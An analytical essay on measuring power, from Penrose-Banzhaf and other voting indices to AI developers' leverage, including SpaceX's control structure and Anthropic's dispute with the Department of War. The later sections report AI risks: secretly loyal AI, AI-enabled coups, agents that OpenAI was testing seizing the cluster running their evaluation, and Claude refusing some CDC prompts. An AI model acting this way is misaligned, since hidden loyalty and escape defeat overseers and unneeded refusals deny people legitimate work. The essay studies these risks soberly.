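Voting theory explicitly models the other parties. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure, named after Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, equates a voter's power with the chance that their vote decides the result. It usually assumes that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, as Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) explain in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*. These assumptions represent ignorance of what the voters want, so the measure describes only the power that the rules confer.

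In an example that Brodie (2011) calls famous in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 per cent of a company's votes, and a motion needs 51 per cent to pass. Three coalitions can pass a motion: 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The holder of 50 per cent is decisive in all three, because each would fail without that vote. The holders of 49 and 1 per cent are each decisive only when they vote with the 50 per cent holder alone, because when all three vote yes, either of them could switch and the motion would still pass.

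The counts are therefore 3, 1 and 1. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways, so the chances of being decisive are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The shareholder with 49 per cent has no more power than the one with 1 per cent.

If the largest holder then buys one percentage point from the second, the holdings become 51, 48 and 1. The largest holder can now pass or defeat anything alone, and the others' power falls to zero. Yet measures of concentration based on shares hardly change. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American competition authorities use to assess markets, is the sum of the squared shares, and it rises from 0.4902 to 0.4906. Someone who tracked only how evenly the world's chips are divided among AI companies could similarly miss the point at which one company no longer needed the others.

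The main alternative to the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the Shapley-Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's score is the share of all possible orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For holdings of 50, 49 and 1, the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the two smaller holders are again equal.

*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) tested the Shapley-Shubik index and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure on shareholders in a large sample of British companies, comparing the results with case studies and expert opinion about when a large shareholder really controls a firm. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fitted this evidence much better. Leech also reports the sociologist James Coleman's argument that the Shapley-Shubik index might mislead because it comes from a theory of how winners divide a prize,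 whereas most votes decide what an organisation will do. A dispute over a licensing law is likewise mostly about whether the law takes effect, so the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the better starting point here.

### An illustration: a firm that needs three others

The same method works for cooperation outside a voting chamber. In an invented example, a firm needs its staff, a cloud supplier and a government to cooperate on a project, and each has an independent one-half chance of doing so. The firm succeeds in only one of the eight possible patterns of cooperation and refusal, the one where all three cooperate.

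The staff, the supplier and the government are each decisive when the other two cooperate, which has a probability of 1/4. Then AI replaces the staff, and later the firm also builds its own data centres.

| Situation | Patterns in which the firm succeeds | Staff decisive | Supplier decisive | Government decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm needs all three | 1 of 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AI replaces the staff | 2 of 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
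| The firm also owns its data centres | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The firm is now four times as likely to succeed, and the staff and the supplier can no longer block it. The government appears to have gained power, since its chance of being decisive has risen from 1/4 to 1.

That rise reflects the loss of other checks on the firm. The government could stop the project in all three situations, so it is no better at blocking the project than before, but its choice now matters more because nobody else would stop a project that it allowed. The fractions in the last column are also the firm's chance of success once it has won the government over, which rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and then to 1. At first, a firm with a friendly president would still have had to persuade two more parties. By the end, the government is the only check, so the project depends entirely on who controls the government.

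The Penrose-Banzhaf measure also undervalues people who can block. If the firm needed ten parties to agree instead of three, each would have only a 1/512 chance of being decisive, even though any of them could stop the project alone. Abizadeh and Vetta propose five conditions that a measure should meet when some voters have vetoes, and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four. One condition is that when a group's unanimous agreement is necessary and sufficient, each member should have at least an equal share of a dictator's power. The firm's three partners should then have at least 1/3 each, but the measure gives them 1/4.

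Abizadeh and Vetta prefer their own Recursive Measure, which they introduced in an earlier paper, *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021). They start from a case like that of the three assassins: three people vote yes under majority rule, so none is decisive, although each helped to pass the motion. They calculate the measure by considering each way of removing one yes vote. There are three ways to do this, each leaving a vote of two to one, and a given voter is decisive in two of them. So each voter gets a score of 2/3 for that vote instead of zero. If removing one vote doesn't make anybody decisive, they repeat the calculation.

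Applied to the firm, the Recursive Measure gives each partner 5/12 at the start. The government's score then rises to 5/8 and finally to 1, while the staff's immediately falls to zero. The pattern is the same as before, except that the partners start with more power.

The Recursive Measure meets all five conditions, but this counts less in its favor because its inventors also chose the conditions. It fails an older condition about the share of power a vetoer should have. Abizadeh and Vetta argue, plausibly, that this older condition concerns how much a vetoer's vote would be worth to someone trying to buy it, not how much power the vetoer has.

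### When one party's choice is linked to another's

Measures of power depend heavily on the assumption that the parties decide independently. A cloud supplier may do whatever the government tells it, and public opinion may influence both staff and ministers. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) shows how the standard quantities change when votes are correlated. In the most extreme case, called the unanimity measure, everyone votes yes with probability one half, and otherwise everyone votes no.

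The table gives the firm's chance of success under four assumptions. In every row, each party still cooperates half the time.

| How the choices are linked | The firm needs all three | AI replaces the staff | The firm also owns its data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three choose independently | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The supplier copies the government, and the staff choose independently | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
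| All three always make the same choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The staff do the opposite of the government, and the supplier chooses independently | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the staff, the supplier and the government always agree, the firm gains nothing by replacing its staff, because they never refuse on their own. If the supplier always does what the government does, the firm gains nothing by building its own data centres. But if the staff refuse whenever the government cooperates, every project fails, and replacing them gives the firm a chance of success. A check is therefore most valuable when it is likely to block projects that the others would allow. For example, employees who would refuse to help a corrupt government are a more valuable check than employees who object only to things that are already illegal.

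The staff's chance of being decisive does not show how useful they are as a separate check. It is 1/4 both when they choose independently and when they oppose the government, and it rises to 1/2 when everyone agrees, even though they then provide no separate check. The measure reflects what would happen if the staff alone changed their choice, regardless of whether they would ever do so. That is reasonable for a measure of capacity, but anyone relying on the staff to stop a project also needs to know what they are likely to do.

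Correlation can also let a party get the outcome it wants without influencing it. Suppose that all three parties always agree and that the firm now needs only the government's support. The staff then always get the outcome they want, although their choice has no effect. In Barry's terms, they have perfect luck and no decisiveness. Kirsch calls a voter's chance of being on the winning side their rate of success, and notes that it can be calculated from decisiveness by a simple formula only when votes are independent and evenly split.

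Another difficulty is that correlation can have different causes. In the second row of the table, the supplier follows the government. If we hold the supplier's choice fixed, the chance that the government could have changed the result is 1/4. But the supplier changes its choice when the government does, so the government determines the result whenever the staff cooperate, which is half the time. Bovens and Beisbart (2011), in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models*, build a measure that includes this causal influence and can give opinion leaders a good deal of power. To use it, an assessor has to know who follows whom, which is harder to find out than how often actors agree.

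Without that knowledge, a simple count can give absurd results. *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes* (Beisbart, 2007) discusses Moshé Machover's objection that votes may be correlated so that nobody is ever decisive. For example, if three regulators decide by majority and always vote alike, no single regulator could change the result, so the count gives all three zero power even though they alone make the decisions.

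### Two proposals for measuring power in AI

The most ambitious proposal for AI is the AI Power Disparity Index. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, want to track how power is shifting among those who build, use and regulate AI. Lazar is one of the authors. They start from Dahl's account of power and describe actor A's power over actor B by six features. For a developer that wants a government to drop a licensing bill, these might be:

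- **Bases:** the resources A can draw on, such as a model that runs the tax office.
- **Means:** how A uses them, for instance by threatening to withdraw the model.
- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect, here the decision on the bill.
- **Degree:** how far A can change the probability of that action, perhaps from 60% to 40%.
- **Cost to A:** the revenue the developer would lose by withdrawing.
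- **Cost to B:** what the government gives up by complying.

These are better questions than how much money or computing capacity a company has. An assessor who asks them will also ask about costs, which partly determine whether a threat is credible. Kim and colleagues warn that the features may not be comparable, in which case nobody can say whether greater resources outweigh better means of using them. They therefore propose publishing a profile of each actor and a written report alongside any numbers. They don't treat equal power as the goal, since governments should have more power than companies over regulation.

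The index exists only as a design so far. To settle its contents, Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each one. Anonymity should make it easier for a charity's representative to disagree with a famous computer scientist. It would not ensure that the experts are right, and some of them would come from companies whose power the index is supposed to measure.

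The design has weaknesses for the test claim. It covers power as people exercise it, so it may miss a capacity that a company has never used. It also analyzes actors in pairs. In the illustration, the government's importance changed because of what happened to the staff and the supplier, and someone who studied only the firm and the government would not have seen why.

The third weakness is the choice of actors. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They put a company's data scientists and AI experts in the technology sector with its executives. If AI replaced those employees, the executives would lose an important check on their power, but the index might not change because the loss would occur within one group. Kim and colleagues expect the final version to use finer divisions, and separating staff from management would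 be a good first step.

In their own first reading of the trends, they take falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models as evidence that the technology sector is gaining power. These are all changes in resources, which are easy to equate with power despite Morriss's warning against doing so. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help a company's rivals and customers.

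*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) proposes a different measure, "power-intelligence", which applies to AI systems themselves. It is an agent's capacity to exert influence over a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The paper treats this capacity separately from the relations between agents, such as competition, dependence and complementarity. It calls systems "dangerous" only if they have both high power-intelligence and relations that could give them an incentive to harm others.

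A measure of power that covers many similar situations could help an assessor distinguish a company that can get its way only under a weak minister from one that can do so under most governments. Separating capacity from incentive could help the assessor avoid the exercise fallacy. But the assessor would still have to decide which situations are similar, and politics has no agreed set of normal conditions.

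### Choices that no formula makes

Even with perfect data, an assessor would have to make some choices, such as which outcomes to count. Suppose that developer A has an 80% chance of blocking a licensing bill if it tries, and a 10% chance of changing a reporting rule. Developer B's chances are 30% and 70%. Averaging the two puts B slightly ahead, at 50% to A's 45%. If the reporting rule has three clauses and we count each as a separate outcome, B's average rises to 60% and A's falls to 27.5%, even though neither company has changed.

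The next choice is how much weight to give each outcome. If the licensing bill matters three times as much as the undivided reporting rule, A leads by 62.5% to 40%. No theory of power supplies these weights, because they depend on what people care about. Calling A simply "more powerful" hides the choice of weights that put it ahead.

An assessor must also make assumptions about how other people will behave. The illustration used a chance of one half to express ignorance, which made it look more dramatic than most real cases. Staff usually do what their employer pays them to do. If the staff and the supplier each have a 90% chance of cooperating, and a sceptical government has a 20% chance, the firm's chance of success starts at 16.2%. It rises to 18% when AI replaces the staff, and to 20% when the firm also owns its data centres. On these numbers, winning over the government would help the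 firm far more than either purchase.

Better estimates require evidence, and Leech lists five kinds that Morriss recommended using together: experiments, thought experiments, natural experiments, expert opinion and information about resources. To estimate whether a regulator could get a banned model off the market, an assessor might look at earlier bans on other software and interview the officials who enforced them. A ministry could test how much it depends on a supplier by working without the supplier's model for a day. Records of open conflict are less informative because they can leave out pressure applied in private. Leech notes that large shareholders often put such pressure on managers instead of voting at company meetings, and large developers may treat ministers in the same way.

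The most serious mistake at this stage is to average over something that the claim holds fixed. The firm that owns its data centres succeeds in four patterns out of eight, but the government cooperates in all four. A reported 50% chance of success would be misleading, because the test claim is about a government that refuses. The firm's chance against such a government is zero, as it was when the firm needed everyone. For the claim to be true, the firm would need a way to carry on after a refusal, perhaps with data centres in a country that the government cannot reach. An assessor can catch the mistake by asking what the firm's chance of success would be if the government had already refused.

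## What AI developers can determine today, and who within them decides

In the cooperation example, the firm, its staff, its supplier and the government each made a single choice. Real companies are harder to treat as one agent. "OpenAI could do this" may mean that its chief executive could order it, that its directors could vote for it, or that three of its engineers could do it tonight without telling anyone. The same evidence can show that the engineers could do it but the directors couldn't, so an assessor has to decide first whose power to assess.

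### Choosing the agent

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and its filings set out who controls it. In 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Buyers get Class A shares, with one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) puts the figure afterwards at more than 82%. Either percentage lets him win every vote that a simple majority decides, so by the Penrose-Banzhaf measure the other shareholders have no voting power in those votes.

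At SpaceX, only the Class B shareholders can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls their votes. Fortune (2026) reports that fund overseers complained in a letter that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who called the dismissal rule "not common", since boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive. Musk's Class B shares also let him elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's draft prospectus.

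Suppose someone claims that SpaceX could remove a safety restriction from Grok against the advice of its own safety team. The verdict depends on the agent:

| Agent | Could it have the restriction removed, or keep it in place? |
|---|---|
| Musk | He could have it removed, if enough engineers carry out the order |
| The other directors | They could advise him, but they could not dismiss him for ignoring them |
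| Public shareholders | They could do neither, though they could sell their shares |
| Key engineers | They could remove it themselves, or delay its removal by refusing together, until Musk replaced them |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | They have no say over the restriction, but could limit the computing capacity for later models |
| The state | It could forbid the change, if it has a suitable law and can enforce it |

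The claim is true of the company and of Musk, but false of nearly everyone else who owns or directs it. If the board could dismiss him, the company would have the same capacity, but several people would have to tolerate how it was used. An assessor who counted only companies would judge power to be equally concentrated in both cases. In June, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026) wrote to SpaceX about its share structure, citing the council's policy that a single class of voting stock keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

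Voting control determines who runs the company, but engineers can still resign and customers can still leave. Semafor describes the US government as "one very important customer" of SpaceX.

### When an AI system itself holds power

Sometimes nobody at the company made the decision. In 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the incident in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

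In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar gives conditions for saying that an AI system itself has power over somebody:

1. The system can substantially affect that person.
2. It has the ability to do otherwise.
3. It is not under the effective control of some other agent.

A program that applies fixed rules fails the third condition because it is a tool of the people who installed it. A system may pass if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control. It doesn't have to be conscious to pass, and Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude pretty clear cases.

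The third condition is the hardest to apply, because control depends on how much time people have. No one at Anthropic chose to refuse any particular CDC prompt, but the company could change the pattern once it knew about it. We might say that Claude had power over an official's work that afternoon, while Anthropic had power over the agency's work that year. Abizadeh's strict account of agential power, unlike Lazar's, requires intentional action, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Someone assessing a company can leave that question open and ask how soon a named person could notice what the model is doing and change it, since a person who could do so within a day has most of the power.

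### What developers already decide

Developers decide what their models refuse to do. Lazar points out that a refusal removes an option from the user, so a company that makes its model safe is also using it to govern people. According to Lin, Anthropic limits the use of Claude in three ways: it trains Claude to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Large customers can negotiate. National security agencies got Claude Gov, a version whose usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and whose monitoring could not interrupt any activity. An ordinary user can only switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Claude's refusal therefore determines what the user can do only if every good alternative also refuses.

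AI developers also decide who gets access to their models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is better evidence of a capacity than a policy document would be, because the company acted and bore the cost. It shows that Anthropic could deny those firms Claude, though they may still have found another model of similar quality.

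AI developers also decide when to release their models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Anthropic chose who would use the model first and for what purposes. Rival developers are the main outside check on such decisions, because holding a model back achieves little once another developer releases an equally capable one.

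The fourth decision is what to publish. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, the methods that keep online communication private. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend this research. Their statement suggested that they were continuing it, and they argued that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

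The NSA reportedly made a request, and the two companies' refusal does not show that they could defy an order. The companies and the agency also agreed on much. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publicly backed the government's call for better encryption.

Each company also has more power to disclose its findings than to suppress them. If both know of the same flaw, either can reveal it alone, but keeping it secret requires both to stay silent. And since two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third might too. So a developer may have little power to suppress a discovery, and a government that wants secrecy needs every discoverer to cooperate.

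### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best evidence of what a developer can do against a government comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Each side refused what the other wanted, and litigation has made much of their correspondence public.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons,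 and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch.

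About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade the military's contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called the company an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

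The letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the letter covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of Department contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the Department had relied on two different procurement laws.

In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott Anthropic. Her ruling left the Department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

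In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

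Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider ban remains unlawful under Lin's ruling.

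### Whether Anthropic could have interfered

The two courts also considered what Anthropic could do. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Lin found unrebutted evidence that the company could not. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Department, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. The two restrictions were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement.

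The government eventually dropped the claim about deployed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users, and reasoned that if a company can enforce its terms through training, a defence system might fail when needed.

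These findings are compatible once we specify when the developer has power. In March, Anthropic could do nothing about the model the Department was already running, but it could decide how a model delivered in September would behave. The Department had some protection against this, because it and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The developer's power depends largely on how well those tests detect hidden changes, which is a technical question.

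The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government's case by arguing that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology, or set conditions on its use, can create an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. This avoids the exercise fallacy, and Pettit would make a similar point about any agent whose restraint depends on its own goodwill. But the argument applies to every supplier of such technology, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic differed in having announced two things it did not want its model to do, but the announcement gave it no extra capacity, and another company could have had the same capacity and preference without saying so.

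### What each side could make happen

| | Anthropic | The Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Made happen | With a court's help, a halt to the wider ban | Anthropic's surrender of most restrictions, and Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems |
| Could only refuse | A contract without the two limits | A contract with them |
| Failed to make happen | The Department's acceptance of the limits | Anthropic's agreement to "all lawful uses", and a lasting boycott by contractors |
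| Did not try | Withholding Claude during the dispute | Forcing supply under the Defense Production Act |

By Dahl's test, the Department had some power over Anthropic, which gave up restrictions it would otherwise have kept. How large Anthropic's own capacity to block looks depends on how we describe the outcome. Anthropic blocked the military from using Claude with no contractual limits, but it could not block the military from using any capable AI model that way, because Hegseth could go to other vendors. Hegseth publicly accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Its actual veto covered the terms on which it would sell its own product, which any supplier can set.

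The government could hurt Anthropic far more than Anthropic could hurt the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The threat still did not make it accept the last two uses, which shows that a government can be able to damage a company severely without being able to make its directors sign an agreement.

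The government was not a single agent either. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security threat, White House officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, and the press reported that the NSA had begun to use the model. A federal judge stopped what the President had ordered. Anthropic owed much of its success to these divisions, and a company facing a government whose courts and ministries all obeyed one person would have had less help. The dispute is no evidence that a leading developer can overrule the United States, but we can infer much less from it about whether one could overrule a small country with one AI supplier and no practical alternative.

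### Users, money and valuations

People who think AI developers are already very powerful often cite their size. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, many more people than any government rules except India's and China's. But OpenAI can't fine, conscript or imprison its users as a government can, and they can close the app. The figure shows how many people a change to ChatGPT would reach, but not how far the change would shift what they believe or do.

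The effect of a developer's spending on elections is similarly hard to determine. A developer can fund candidates who oppose a licensing bill, but some of them would have won anyway, and most probably opposed the bill already. The amount spent therefore doesn't measure the company's influence. Better evidence would be legislators who changed their position after receiving support, compared with similar legislators whom the company ignored. Campaigns' own spending on AI-generated advertisements is a different matter, because the politicians are the customers and choose the message.

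Anthropic's valuation rose during months when the company could not get two sentences into a military contract, so valuation alone can be a badly misleading measure of a developer's power. In the California case, the government cited the rise as one reason the company needed no injunction. Lin answered that the rise reflected her earlier order suspending the measures.

### Rivals, chips and cloud

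The time a customer would need to replace a supplier is a better guide to the supplier's power than its size. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model after the designation. These customers could leave, but not immediately. Open-weight models strengthen customers' position further, because a developer cannot withdraw a copy that a ministry already runs on its own machines. The ministry would still need the computers and staff to run the model, and would be at a disadvantage if it were much worse than closed models.

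Developers are often in a weaker position with their own suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Computing capacity is also concentrated at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These facts suggest that most developers could not easily replace a chip maker or cloud provider that stopped supplying them. They don't prove that a supplier could dictate terms, since a chip maker that cut off a large developer would lose the sales, and a government might forbid it. An assessor would want to know how much spare capacity other suppliers have, how long existing contracts last, and how much work it takes to move a model to different chips.

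Sometimes the supplier is also a competitor. Axios reports that Anthropic has a contract to buy computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's owner, for $1.25 billion a month. Musk, who has the final say over Grok, therefore also has the final say over some of the computers Anthropic uses. But SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $4.69 billion, and three months of Anthropic's payments would equal about 80% of that revenue. If Musk cut Anthropic off, it would have to find other data centres, but SpaceX would also need another customer of that size.

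## How advanced AI could free a developer from needing others' cooperation

SpaceX and Anthropic each have something the other needs, which limits what either can demand. Every developer has similar ties to engineers, chip makers, customers and governments. People who forecast that a developer will become dangerously powerful usually expect advanced AI to weaken these ties. In terms of Abizadeh's formula, they expect the developer to need less assistance to bring about an outcome, or to overcome more resistance. An assessor should find out which of these changes a forecaster expects, because they require different evidence. A model that can do an engineer's job may reduce the assistance a company needs, but its ability to do that job is weak evidence that the company could hold out against the police.

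### People who can refuse

In a September 2026 post, Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argued that political power has always depended on labour, because governments needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. Ball thinks autonomous machines, automated offices and revenue from data centres could remove these needs. People might then keep the right to vote but have little to bargain with.

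Rose Hadshar makes a similar point about large projects of any kind in her profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but a developer with a large AI workforce could do it without persuading them.

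The LessWrong forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* explains why this matters for seizing a state. Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination problem. A colonel who receives an unlawful order may obey if he expects the other colonels to obey, and refuse if he expects them to refuse, so the plotters have to convince them all that the coup will succeed. Democracies make this difficult because many different offices can delay an unlawful order, professional norms discourage people from obeying it, and everyone knows which government the others regard as legitimate. These defences work only if the plotters need many people, and machines that obeyed whoever commanded them would do so regardless of which side others took.

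Kulveit and colleagues describe whole populations losing this kind of bargaining power without anyone planning it. In the forecasts about developers, someone gains the capacity that others lose.

That person is more likely to be a head of government than a developer. A president already has the legal authority to command soldiers and officials, and lacks only their unconditional obedience. A company that replaced all its engineers with AI would no longer have to worry that they might refuse, but it would still have no army, courts or power to tax. Like the firm that replaced its staff and built its own data centres, it could still do nothing without the government.

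A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI becomes dependent on whoever trained it. Generals could no longer mutiny, but the developer might be able to make the AI disobey the ruler. Whether automating an army strengthens the ruler or the developer depends on whose orders the AI follows when the two disagree.

### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence to seize a state. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. They identify three risk factors.

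The first is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader rather than to the law. Davidson and colleagues worry most about such AI in the armed forces. They expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition could easily push them to adopt the weapons without adequate safeguards. After a coup, the new rulers could use AI to replace people who went on strike, and eventually to replace their own supporters, whom dictators have always had to keep content.

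A loyal AI workforce would remove a check that exists inside a developer today. Grok's engineers can delay the removal of a safety restriction by refusing together to carry it out. They could not do so if AI did their work and took orders only from Musk.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing the interests of a few people. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders within AI projects the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with loyal AI, because then no other human would need to know. An entire AI workforce could also come from a few compromised systems. Hidden loyalty matters a great deal for the test claim because it could give a company control over forces it does not own, including AI in ministries and the army that the government wrongly believes is on its side.

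Governments can test an AI themselves instead of relying on its supplier's assurances. The Department of War and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it. But 80,000 Hours points out that outsiders might find a hidden loyalty very hard to detect if one company's AI were much more sophisticated than everyone else's.

A company would have such an advantage if it kept its best AI to itself, and this exclusive access is the third risk factor. Senior people in a company or a government could use capabilities nobody else has to increase their power until they can stage a coup. Developers already use some models they have not released to the public, and Anthropic chose who could use Mythos first. These cases show that a company can control access to a capability, but not that the capability is enough to defeat a state.

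An executive who planned to seize power with AI would also need it to reliably follow instructions, and would have to consider that it might turn on its user. 80,000 Hours lists this fear among the reasons why power may stay distributed. Paul Christiano (2026), who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discusses a recent incident in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

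### Cotra's argument about a lead of a few months

Davidson and colleagues describe what a company could do with a large advantage in AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company could get such an advantage from a very small one. The argument has five premises:

1. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another.
2. AI will enormously accelerate AI research.
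3. A lead of a few months will then amount to a much larger gap in capability.
4. Neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI systems will be able to defend against the leader's AI.
5. The leader can turn this position into power over the state.

The leading AI developers are close to one another. Cotra wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, from April, described a smaller leading group, with Anthropic and OpenAI dominating the business, Google and Chinese developers racing to catch up, and Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep pace. According to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese models are always months behind American ones on benchmarks of general capability.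 These accounts differ on who is in the leading group, but all are consistent with a lead of months rather than years.

**AI will accelerate AI research.** This premise is a forecast, but prominent researchers now expect it to happen soon. In lectures in November, Christiano said we would likely see much faster progress within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of a stronger view, that unless developers slow down, Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) that could overthrow the government within a year. Christiano mainly fears that such AI would act for itself, but his estimate also bears on what a company could do if it kept control.

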